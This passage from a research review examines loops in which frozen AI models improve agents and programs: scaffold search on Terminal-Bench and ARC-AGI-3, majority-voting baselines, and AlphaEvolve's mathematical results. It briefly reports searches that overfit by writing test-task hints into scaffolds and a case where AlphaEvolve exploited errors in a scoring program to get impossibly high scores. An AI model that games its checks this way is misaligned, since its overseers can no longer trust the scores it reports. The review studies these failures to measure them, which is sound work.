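Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent. Each had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same initial research agent. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the production agent. The evolved agent's runs neared their final grade after about 20 steps, and the production agent's after about 40. A real doubling of speed would count as compounding, but the researchers consider three runs too few to establish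 it. The similar final grades are also hard to interpret, because if the tasks or the base model allow little beyond 0.78, a better improver could show its advantage only by getting there sooner.

*FreeEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison and found a clearer result. The improver is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a file of instructions on how to run a search, including what to test, how often to repeat a test, which versions to pursue and when to stop. A longer process rewrites these instructions and judges each version by the agents Claude Code produces with it. Kong and colleagues then ran Claude Code with the original and rewritten instructions, using the same unmodified starting agent and the same budget. Over four benchmarks, the original instructions raised held-out scores by 0.6 points on average, and the rewritten ones raised them by 6.9 points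 more than that. Instructions that a model had rewritten without seeing any results did worse on all four.

This is good evidence that experience can improve an improver whose weights are frozen. But it covers only one generation, because the process that rewrote the instructions kept using the original ones. The rewriting also had 24 hours on five machines, up to ten times the machine time of the 12-hour search that used the result, so it is worthwhile only if people reuse the instructions. Instructions learned on customer-service tasks raised the score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, from 56.5% to 64.3%, but lowered it on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 81.4% to 76.5%. Instructions learned on both customer service and Terminal-Bench helped on all four benchmarks.

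### How strong the base model has to be

Kong and colleagues also varied the model that ran the improvement process while keeping the agent it worked on the same. The customer-service agent solved 33.3% of held-out tasks at the start. It ended at 32.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the improver, 47.1% with Sonnet 4.6, 40.2% with Opus 4.6, 49.4% with Opus 4.7 and 51.7% with Opus 4.8. The test had only 29 held-out tasks and one search per model, so the order among the stronger models may be chance. But the gap between Haiku and the rest resembles the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in STOP, which used much weaker models three years earlier.

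Both results suggest that a loop works only if the improver has a certain level of skill. It has to diagnose a failure, write a correct change and recognise whether the change helped. If it usually gets one of these wrong, another round gives it more chances to do damage. Models above this level can still differ widely in how much they improve, and neither experiment shows that reaching it makes r exceed 1.

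### Why the gains stall

Recognising a better version of an agent may be harder than producing one. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Resolution Hypothesis* that agent evolution often stalls because tests are too noisy to pick out the real improvements among the proposed changes, and they find support for this across seven methods and six models.

On a random sample of 50 tasks, an agent that solves half of all tasks will get a score that typically differs from 50% by about 7 points. The difference between two such scores varies by about 10 points, so a rewrite that truly adds 3 points will beat the old version only about 62% of the time, while a useless one will do so about half the time. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the noise but does not remove it. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many tests. If each gain is 0.8 times the one before,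 the number of tests needed grows by 56% per round and is about nine times as large after five rounds. An agent with a fixed testing budget may therefore stop making progress even if it keeps finding good rewrites.

Some plateaus end when the agent changes how it searches. In *Organon* (2026), an agent can revise its search procedure during a run. On one problem, the agent packed circles to maximize the sum of their radii, and raised that sum from 0.96 to 2.60 within three attempts. Much later, it gained less than 0.0001 over 17 attempts, until it began giving each new attempt its best arrangement as checked data. On another geometry problem, a record stood for 35 attempts until the agent changed how it allotted computing time. There was no second run that kept the old procedure, so these plateaus may have ended anyway. Both revisions came late, after the agent had made most of the possible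 gain. On a third problem, planning data transfers between cloud providers, no revision helped. The agent set its record at attempt 24 and never beat it, and its own analysis found that independent designs had all arrived at the same main costs.

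## Scaffold gains tested against equal spending on plain sampling

A search for better scaffolds runs an agent on the same tasks repeatedly, and the repetition alone can raise the score. If a search tries five scaffolds that are each only as good as the original, and a researcher counts every task that at least one of them solved, the score will rise, but five attempts with the original scaffold would raise it just as much.

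If a search learns from the tests of the tasks used for the final score, it can overfit by writing hints about those tasks into the scaffold. Held-out tasks reveal this, but they do not reveal whether a gain comes only from using more compute. For example, an agent might rewrite its control code to answer every question five times and submit the most common answer. Its score would rise on new tasks too, although it has only rediscovered parallel sampling. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides a measured gain into overfitting, extra compute per task, and a remainder that sets an upper limit on real improvement. Overfitting or extra compute explained a large share of the gain in many of the settings it covers.

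### Terminal-Bench with five attempts per task

Wang and colleagues compared scaffold evolution with plain sampling on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method got five attempts per task and started from a scaffold whose only tool ran shell commands. In sequential refinement, the agent read a summary of each attempt before making the next. In scaffold evolution, the agent attempted all the tasks, then a second agent using the same model rewrote the scaffold based on the results. This cycle repeated. A per-task version rewrote the scaffold separately for each task.

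The scaffold evolution runs used an existing system, AHE, with the component that looks up scaffolds other people have already tuned for the benchmark switched off. The comparison left out the cost of writing the edits, which slightly favoured the evolution methods. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Method | No tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
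| Single attempt, initial scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task scaffold evolution | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

When the agents had no tests to learn from, scaffold evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the initial scaffold. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Parallel sampling, in which the model chose among five of its own attempts, improved the scores of all three models.

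In the results with tests, parallel sampling scores 82.0% in both the pass@1 and pass@5 columns because the tests selected its answer from five attempts. The pass@1 figure is therefore not a single-attempt rate, and comparing it with the 69.7% for scaffold evolution would exaggerate the advantage of sampling.

The pass@5 column is a fairer comparison, since it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, whichever method is used. Scaffold evolution reached 79.0%, parallel sampling 82.0% and sequential refinement 87.1%. The gap between scaffold evolution and parallel sampling comes almost entirely from GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 64.6% with evolution and 74.1% with sampling. For GPT-5.4, evolution was 2 points ahead. But sequential refinement, in which the agents use the same number of attempts to revise their solutions instead of the scaffold, beat scaffold evolution with all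 three models, by 4 to 13 points.

A better scaffold should also raise the success rate of a single attempt. That rate rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, even on the tasks whose tests the search had used. This 2.1-point rise may be chance, because GPT-5.4 mini's single-attempt score with the unchanged initial scaffold differed by 2.5 points between two sets of runs (59.4% and 56.9%).

To test for overfitting, Wang and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best one, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 did not help, as its held-out score went from 63.3% to 63.0%.

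This test could miss a real gain of a few points, because each of its 34 tasks is worth about 3 points. The choice of scaffold was even noisier, because it relied on only ten validation tasks, worth 10 points each. The search may have produced a better scaffold but failed to pick it, which is how Zeng and colleagues explain many stalled searches.

The edits were sensible. The evolved scaffolds reminded the agent to produce the required file early, warned it when time was running out, and stopped it from finishing without checking its work. The per-task edits mostly recorded fixes for one task. For example, after the agent miscounted the tokens in a dataset, the next scaffold contained the right counting method and facts about that dataset. Wang and colleagues judge that a competent agent could rediscover most such information in a single attempt, so storing it saved time but rarely turned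 a failure into a success. The longer prompts may also have offset some of the benefit.

### When a reusable scaffold would be worth more

Equal compute on the test tasks is a strict standard for scaffold search, because the search is done only once, while parallel sampling needs extra attempts on every task. Suppose a search takes 1,000 runs, and parallel sampling adds four attempts to each task. If the scaffold helps as much on new tasks as the extra attempts would, the search achieves the same gain with fewer runs once there are more than 250 tasks. The value of scaffold evolution therefore depends heavily on whether its gains transfer to new tasks.

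Some later methods try to make the search find reusable improvements. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rejects any edit that mentions a particular task or contains code that only particular tasks would trigger. It also asks the agent where the scaffold got in its way, and keeps a complaint only if the record of the run supports it. Over five rounds, GPT-5.4's pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 54% to 66%. The researchers report that the scaffold also helped on held-out tasks and with other models. The search started from a scaffold with a single shell command, so part of the 12-point gain may come from features that well-developed scaffolds already have.

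*TransHarness* (2026) reports smaller gains with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In four comparisons on full task sets, its evolved scaffolds scored 2.2 to 5.6 points higher than the originals, but all four confidence intervals included zero. On 16 tasks with combinations of requirements that the search had not encountered, one scaffold's score rose from 68.8% to 93.8%, with a confidence interval of 0 to 50 points for the gain. The searches took a lot of compute. A competing method, Self-Harness, used 1,000 scored runs and about 4.2 billion tokens.

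The flat result on Terminal-Bench shows how easily a search can produce a gain that doesn't transfer. It does not show that scaffold improvements never transfer, since Kong and colleagues found clearer held-out gains when they let a process rewrite the instructions for running a search.

### Majority voting on mathematics questions

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether automatically designed scaffolds could beat a majority-voting scaffold, which a person can write in a few minutes. The test used AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions in each year's set. Every scaffold could call a small frozen model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question.

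Gideoni and colleagues compared ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs scaffolds, with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary code search. As a baseline, they had a stronger model write 50 scaffolds without seeing any earlier ones, and kept the best. The searches chose scaffolds by running each 2024 question three times. The researchers then ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions and ten times on the 2025 questions, which no search had used. The table gives accuracy in percent.

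| Scaffold | 2024, three runs | 2024, ten runs | 2025, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 26.7 | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 34.4 | 29.7 | 25.7 |
| Best of 50 independent designs | 35.6 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| Best of 50, with extra testing | – | 30.7 | 29.0 |
| Majority vote of 5 | 28.9 | 34.0 | 25.0 |
| Majority vote of 10 | 32.2 | 37.0 | 28.7 |

ShinkaEvolve and the independent designs appeared to beat majority voting during the search, but their advantage disappeared with more runs. The best independent design fell from 35.6% to 26.7% on the same questions, because its selection from 50 candidates was partly due to luck. On the 2025 questions, a majority vote of ten beat every search that relied on three runs.

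The search had been producing good scaffolds but failing to identify them, and extra testing removed much of this problem. When the researchers re-tested promising designs on more runs before choosing one, the independent designs reached 29.0% on the 2025 questions, about the same as the majority vote.

ShinkaEvolve builds new scaffolds from earlier ones, so its gains could in principle compound. But it did no better than the independent designs. Gideoni and colleagues estimate a 49% chance that a run of the ShinkaEvolve scaffold would beat a run of the best independent design. Their simple sampling methods also performed well in searches for mathematical bounds.

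The experiment covers one small model, and its AIME questions suit voting because every answer is a whole number, which makes identical answers easy to count. The same kind of voting does not work for a thousand-line program.

Some scaffold searches result in majority voting. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examines the multi-agent designs that ADAS and a similar system, AFlow, produce. Designs with voting over repeated answers accounted for most of the benefit. On two benchmarks, AFlow's final design did little more than generate repeated answers and take a vote.

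### Games in which scaffold evolution helped

Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for a better scaffold to help. The models already solve most of its tasks, and a shell is enough for most of those. The researchers therefore turned to games where current agents still have much room for improvement, success depends on adapting to unfamiliar rules, and the game gives detailed feedback throughout.

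ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal. For each level the agent completes, its score depends on the square of the ratio of a person's action count to its own, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. Reasoning between actions does not count as an action.

Each agent could take up to 2,000 actions in each of 25 games. With a fixed scaffold, it could only revise its strategy as it played. In a second version it could also keep notes, and in a third it could write skills, tools and hooks (rules that run automatically when a given event occurs).

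| Model | Fixed scaffold | Notes | Notes, skills, tools and hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

Both models scored about 80% higher with the fully editable scaffold than with the fixed one. Claude Opus 4.8 also completed more levels, averaging 6.2 out of 7.3 per game instead of 4.5. For GPT-5.6 Terra, adding tools to notes mainly saved actions, since the number of completed levels rose only from 4.6 to 4.8.

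Much of the gain came from programs the model wrote. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match symbols that could be rotated or reflected. With notes alone, it misread the size of the symbols and took 1,320 actions trying combinations on the second level without solving it. With tools, it wrote a program that extracted each symbol's pixels and compared every rotation and reflection. It then solved the level in 32 actions and the whole game in 256.

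In another game, arrows rotate rings of tiles, and the player has to bring certain tiles to marked positions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that searched through sequences of moves, and needed 20 actions for the last level. It needed 133 when it had only notes, and a person needed 159. In a third game, Opus 4.8 wrote planners that predicted where moving objects would be, and it was the only agent in any version to finish the game.

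Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them about 132 times, while GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 20 and ran them about 197 times. Using a tool ten times makes up for the work of writing it, so an early gain can reduce the work needed for later ones. But the agents replaced many tools as the levels changed. In the symbol game, GPT-5.6 Terra ended up with 17 different tools, roughly one for each level layout.

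The comparison favours tools in two ways. The budget counted game actions but not the computation between them, so an agent could run a long search without lowering its score. The agent with only notes also could not write a program to analyse the picture. Part of the gain may therefore come from being allowed to write programs rather than from repeatedly improving the scaffold. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's developer, ARC Prize, describes similar behaviour in a scaffold that let GPT-6 Astra run its own code. The model wrote parsers, search programs and planners for each game.

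Wang and colleagues set a stricter budget on EdgeBench, where agents write programs that play complex computer games. Each agent had 12 hours, including time spent editing the scaffold. The fixed scaffolds were Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have developed extensively for their own models. With scaffold updates every three submissions or two hours, whichever came first, Claude Opus 4.8's best scores averaged 54.7 over five games, compared with 48.3 for sequential refinement. GPT-5.4's averaged 49.8, compared with 45.9. These gains, 13% and 8.5%, are much smaller than those on ARC-AGI-3. Sequential refinement scored higher in three of the ten comparisons.

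The scores at two-hour intervals give some evidence on whether the gains compound. With Claude Opus 4.8, scaffold evolution was ahead by an average of 1 point after two hours and 6 points after both six and twelve hours. With GPT-5.4, it was 8 points behind after two hours and 4 points ahead after both six and twelve. If better scaffolds had kept making further improvements easier, the lead should have continued to grow after six hours. However, with five games and two runs of each, a slow change would be hard to detect.

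These gains apply to one game at a time. Each agent started every game with the original scaffold, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether tools from one game helped in another. Most would not help, because a program that reads one game's symbols is useless in a game without them. The experiments show that a frozen model can adapt to an unfamiliar task by changing its scaffold, but not that it becomes generally better at such tasks.

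### Which parts of a scaffold matter

If only one part of a scaffold limits an agent, dividing a search equally among all the parts may achieve nothing. Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, found this pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. They divided the agent's instructions into its role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and rules for checking and correcting itself. An automatic method then wrote each part by trying changes and keeping those that helped.

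The agent solved 64.2% of 134 held-out tasks with no added instructions. Adding only the self-correction rules that the method wrote raised the score to 76.1%. Each of the other parts, used alone, raised it by at most 3 points, and none of those gains was statistically significant. The useful rules were to stop repeating an action that has no effect, open a closed container before taking something from it, check that the object is in hand before placing it, and stop once the task is done.

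The method scored only 65.7% when it worked on all four parts. Its budget of 64 trial runs allowed 16 per part, which was too few to test and accept even one change, so all four parts stayed empty. An experimenter who had tried only this version would have concluded that the scaffold could not be improved.

The size of the gain from self-correction rules is uncertain. It was 11.9 points with 32 trial runs but 8.2 points with 64, and the 64-run result was not quite statistically significant. In a further set of experiments, the gain was 5.2 points. The unmodified agent scored 67.2% in that set, compared with 64.2% earlier, so scores can differ by 3 points without any change to the instructions. On WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, even the full budget produced no self-correction rule worth keeping. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that shopping tasks lack a recurring mistake that a general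 rule could prevent.

*Harness^2* (2026) reports a gain spread more evenly across the scaffold's parts. An evolved scaffold raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score on office tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the skills lowered the score by 5.3 points, removing the scripts by 3.7 and removing the added prompts by 1.5. These losses sum to 10.5 points, more than the 8.4-point gain. Some parts may work better together, for example if a skill specifies when to run a script. But the difference is only about 2 points, and the experiment was not designed to measure such interactions.

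Which parts of a scaffold help most also depends on the task and the model. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested human-designed scaffolds with ten open-weight models. On repairs to existing software, a complex scaffold helped weak models much more than strong ones. In public results they analysed, the advantage of one complex scaffold over a minimal one fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with a stronger model. On larger, more open-ended projects, the stronger models benefited more, because only they could reliably use the extra features.

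Hu and colleagues then added features one at a time to a minimal scaffold for building whole programs. Structured tools for reading and editing files helped consistently, as did assistant agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the program's behaviour with the original. General-purpose assistants and automatic shortening of the conversation could make results worse. With all the features, two strong models gained 7.4 and 6.2 points. A search over scaffolds therefore has to find the features that suit its model and task.

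### One model with two scaffolds

A change of scaffold can matter far more than these gains suggest. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on non-public ARC-AGI-3 games with two scaffolds. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the other.

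Extra spending does not explain the difference. The standard scaffold's 62.7% run cost about $26,000, while the 99.9% run, which used the scaffold that preserved the model's reasoning, cost about $19,000. At every reasoning-effort setting, the reasoning-preserving scaffold cost less and scored at least 96.7%, while the standard one never exceeded 62.7%.

People designed both scaffolds, so this is evidence that the score depends on the scaffold, not that the model improved itself. It does show that a frozen model's score under one scaffold can be far below its scaffold ceiling. Someone who knew only the standard result might have attributed the missing 37 points to a limit of the model's weights.

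OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that enabling the same two features together raised an earlier model's score on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the standard scaffold and 38.3% with both features, while producing about one sixth as much text. The standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score for its own model, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra found a larger difference.

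The starting scaffold therefore affects how much an agent appears to improve itself. An agent that began with the standard scaffold could triple its score with one edit that preserved its reasoning, but it would have much less to gain if its developer had already made that change.

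## How AlphaEvolve searches over code, and what it found

Scaffold search is meant to improve an agent at a whole class of tasks, while evolutionary code search usually looks for one excellent program for one problem. The best-known evolutionary system is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Using frozen models, it found several mathematical constructions better than any previously published.

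### One pass through the loop

A person first supplies a description of the problem, an initial program and a scoring program, which serves as the verifier. The initial program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The person also marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The scoring program runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.

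AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle. Its software draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, and any equations or papers the person has provided. A model replies with edits to the parent, each giving a passage of code to find and its replacement. The software applies the edits, runs the scoring program on the resulting child, and stores the child in the database, where it may later become a parent.

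AlphaEvolve uses two models to write the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast, so it can try many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produces better ones.

The database has to favour good programs without filling up with near-copies of the best one, so it combines two older methods. One keeps the best program of each of several kinds, and the other divides the programs into groups that evolve largely separately. Scoring one program can take around 100 hours of computing time, so AlphaEvolve can run easy tests first and drop the programs that fail them. The model can also suggest instructions for its own prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these instructions in a second database.

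### Two generations of a circle-packing program

An invented example shows how edits build on one another. Suppose the task is to place five circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The scoring program returns this sum, or zero if any circles overlap or extend outside the square. The initial program divides the square into two rows of three cells and puts a circle of radius 1/6 in each of five cells, which gives a score of 0.833.

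In the first generation, the model is given this program and its score. One child program enlarges the circles without moving them, so the circles overlap and the program scores zero. Another puts a circle in each corner and one in the centre. Equal circles in this arrangement can each have a radius of 0.207, for a score of 1.036.

In the second generation, the software picks the better child as the parent, and the model edits it so that the radii can differ. The corner circles grow to 0.25, where they touch one another, and the central circle shrinks to 0.104 to fit between them. The score rises to 1.104. This edit only makes sense once there is a circle in each corner, so it depends on the previous edit, but the model did not have to produce both at once.

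A later edit might replace the fixed positions with a routine that tries thousands of small moves and keeps the ones that raise the score. For most of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search routines like this instead of the constructions themselves. Each routine had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. One slow call to the model could therefore lead to millions of quick trials. Routines that did well early in a run made large improvements to crude constructions, while those that did well later made fine adjustments to good ones. In a larger circle-packing problem, AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum of radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

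### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is based on FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch used the same basic loop and found new solutions to a combinatorics problem and better rules for packing items into bins. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

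| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Model samples | Millions | Thousands are enough |
| Models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Leading models, with a benefit from stronger ones |
| Prompt | Earlier solutions only | Earlier solutions, background and feedback |
| Scoring a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many specialised chips at once |
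| Scores to improve | One | Several at once |

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, an independent review, New York University computer scientist Davis (2025) calls the drop from millions of samples to thousands remarkable and asks for an explanation. The table doesn't explain the drop, because the model, prompts, program size and scoring all changed together. It also doesn't show that the search used a thousand times less computation, since each AlphaEvolve sample can involve a stronger model and far more computing time for scoring. A strong model may have been of little use in FunSearch, which let it edit only a few lines and gave it little information.

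### Results and their baselines

AlphaEvolve's most publicised result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The usual method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and for 56 years nobody had found a general method of the same type that needed fewer. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for complex matrices. Because the method also works on blocks of larger matrices, the number of multiplications needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows as n^2.792 instead of n^2.807.

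The model made 15 successive edits to a standard optimisation program, changing how the program chose its starting values, measured its error and adjusted its guesses. The evolved program, not the model itself, then found the 48-multiplication method. The scoring program rounded the numbers to whole and half values and checked that the result was exact. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes.

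Davis doubts that the 48-multiplication method is useful in practice. It involves complex numbers even when the matrices are real, and each complex multiplication takes three real multiplications. Multiplying two real matrices would therefore take between 50 and 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of the 48 are complex. Mathematicians know methods for multiplying n×n matrices in which the number of operations grows only as about n^2.37, but these are too cumbersome to use.

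AlphaEvolve also worked on the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Mathematicians have proved only that the maximum is at most 868, so nobody knows how close 593 is to it.

AlphaEvolve also improved on strong baselines in practical problems. In Google's data centres, spare processor capacity is wasted when a machine runs out of memory. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that ranks machines for each new job. The new rule beat the existing one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and after Google deployed it, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in an important program used to train Gemini. The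 program ran 23% faster on average than with the rule that Google's engineers had designed. In another test, AlphaEvolve made a program for attention, the central operation in language models, 32% faster, even though the code already came from an optimising compiler. Experts confirmed that the new version was correct for every possible input.

### Which results others matched or improved

Some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical records were soon broken. One problem asks how flat a function can be after it has been combined with a shifted copy of itself, on a scale with a maximum of 1. AlphaEvolve raised the best known value from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a solution in the direction that improves it fastest. After seeing this result, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve for longer,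 as they describe in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Within a few hours it had also switched to gradient-based methods, and it eventually reached 0.961. The first run had set a record but stopped far below what the system could achieve.

AlphaEvolve also set records for packing 11 and 12 hexagons into a larger hexagon. Johann Schellhorn refined these packings and pointed out that AlphaEvolve had not made them fully symmetric. In late 2025, Georgiev and colleagues still listed 593 as the best known value for the kissing number.

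At least one reported improvement had a weak baseline. In a problem from Fourier analysis where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve improved one published construction from 0.3523 to 0.3521. But a different approach had already given 0.3283, and other mathematicians had announced 0.3102. AlphaEvolve reached 0.3216 when the researchers set it up to use the approach behind 0.3283.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source evolutionary search that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Much simpler methods have also done well on some of these problems.

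### How much the model and the evolution each contribute

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time. One version removed evolution by giving the models the same initial program every time, so no edit could build on an earlier one. Another left background about the problem out of the prompt. A third used only the small model to write edits. The other two versions evolved only one function and left out the evolved prompt instructions, respectively.

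Every reduced version did worse than the full system with the same amount of computing, averaged over three runs. The researchers tested all the reduced versions on matrix multiplication, but only the one without evolution and the one without background on kissing numbers.

The version without evolution used the same models and budget as the full system but did worse, which suggests that the full system's gains did not come from extra attempts alone. But it is only one form of parallel sampling, and a better-designed one might have done better. The version with only the small model kept the evolution and also did worse than the full system. Evolution and the larger model therefore both contributed, but the paper shows the results only as curves on a combined scale, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the larger model.

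How much the model contributes also depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about 1/15 as much per unit of input and 1/30 as much per unit of output. On a fairly easy inequality, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls to do as well. If the calls were of similar length, it was roughly 7 to 15 times cheaper to use. The researchers beat the published record on this problem for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing models sometimes worked better than using only the strongest, perhaps because the weaker ones suggested different approaches.

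Sometimes the model produced the answer with little or no evolution. For a famous inequality whose best possible example is a bell curve, AlphaEvolve proposed a bell curve immediately or within two rounds, probably because the problem was in the model's training data.

### Successes and stalls on 67 problems

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. They reported that it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Davis pointed out that they had described only the successes, which made the results hard to judge. He also asked how much human effort and how many attempts the successes had required.

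Georgiev and colleagues, among them the mathematician Terence Tao, answered part of this criticism by reporting every problem they tried, including ones from the first paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of 67 problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. His team got comparable results in a day or two, often in fields where they were not experts.

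Some of the results apply to infinitely many cases. One problem is to find the smallest set that contains a line in every direction in a space with finitely many points. The researchers scored each program on many such spaces at once, which favoured general rules over tricks that worked for one size. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a rule slightly better than the known one. Deep Think, another Gemini system, proved a formula for the size of the sets, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that Lean could check. In four and five dimensions, the mathematicians had to check Deep Think's proofs by hand.

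Mathematicians also used AlphaEvolve to confirm what they believed was the complete answer to a problem about polynomials. Its examples showed that the correct answer was slightly different, because the mathematicians had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions. They proposed two new inequalities based on these examples, and another mathematician, Tang, later proved both.

The stalls are easiest to measure on problems that mathematicians have already solved. For one inequality, the best constant is about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 when it evolved search routines, and only 1.5 when it looked for a general rule. In another test, the researchers hid that the problem concerned prime numbers. AlphaEvolve identified a function from number theory as important but reached only 0.938, compared with a known bound of 0.993. In spreading points over a sphere so that the closest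 two are as far apart as possible, it matched the best results for small numbers of points but fell slightly short for 200.

AlphaEvolve also failed to find counterexamples to several famous conjectures. These failures say little about its ability, since the conjectures may be true.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but take a long time to find because they require the right combination of standard ideas. They do not expect it to help with problems that need a deep new insight.

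### How expert hints changed the results

A run that has stalled may still be far below what the same model can do. One problem is to find a small set of points in a q × q grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. Including nearly all q² points is a simple solution, so the aim is to leave out as many as possible. Mathematicians knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points when q is a perfect square. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only some multiple of q log q.

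The researchers then told AlphaEvolve that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, but not how. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually found several that left out about q^(3/2). For q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million, roughly 11 times q log q, which is about 94,000. The model could evidently have written the better programs before the hint, but the search had not led it to them.

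Other problems required more specific hints. One asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. Mathematicians try to minimize the square of the set's size divided by n. The previous record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covered every difference up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat this until the researchers showed it code for a known family of sets. It then reached 2.6390. Much of the knowledge behind the new record came from that hint.

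Hints did not always enable AlphaEvolve to match known results. On the inequality with the known constant of 1.5675, its best general rule improved from 1.5 to about 1.533 after the researchers pointed it to an earlier construction. Its new solutions were mostly variations on that construction. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve generally used advice as fully as it could but kept to the advice's basic idea. It always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem.

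The scoring program matters as much as the hints. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, the researchers scored the distances between the cylinders instead of counting the touching pairs. This gave partial credit for getting closer, and the search went faster and worked better. Errors in a scoring program can also mislead the search. In the first problem the team tried, the scoring program estimated areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve kept finding irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because of estimation errors.

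### What carries over from one run to the next

AlphaEvolve shows that a loop around frozen models can produce new, verified results that no single attempt was known to have produced. But these results aren't evidence that the gains compound, because a run improves the program for its problem and leaves the search system mostly unchanged.

Two features of AlphaEvolve come close to self-improvement. It evolves search routines that improve circle packings or sets of numbers, but the models that write these routines get no better at writing them. It also evolves prompt instructions, which change how the models search and helped on matrix multiplication. However, Novikov and colleagues do not report carrying these instructions from one problem to the next, or testing whether better instructions led to still better ones.

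Gains can carry over between related problems within a single run. Georgiev and colleagues got much better results when AlphaEvolve worked on several versions of a geometric problem at once, with different numbers of points and dimensions. A search routine that worked well for one version was often a good starting point for the others.

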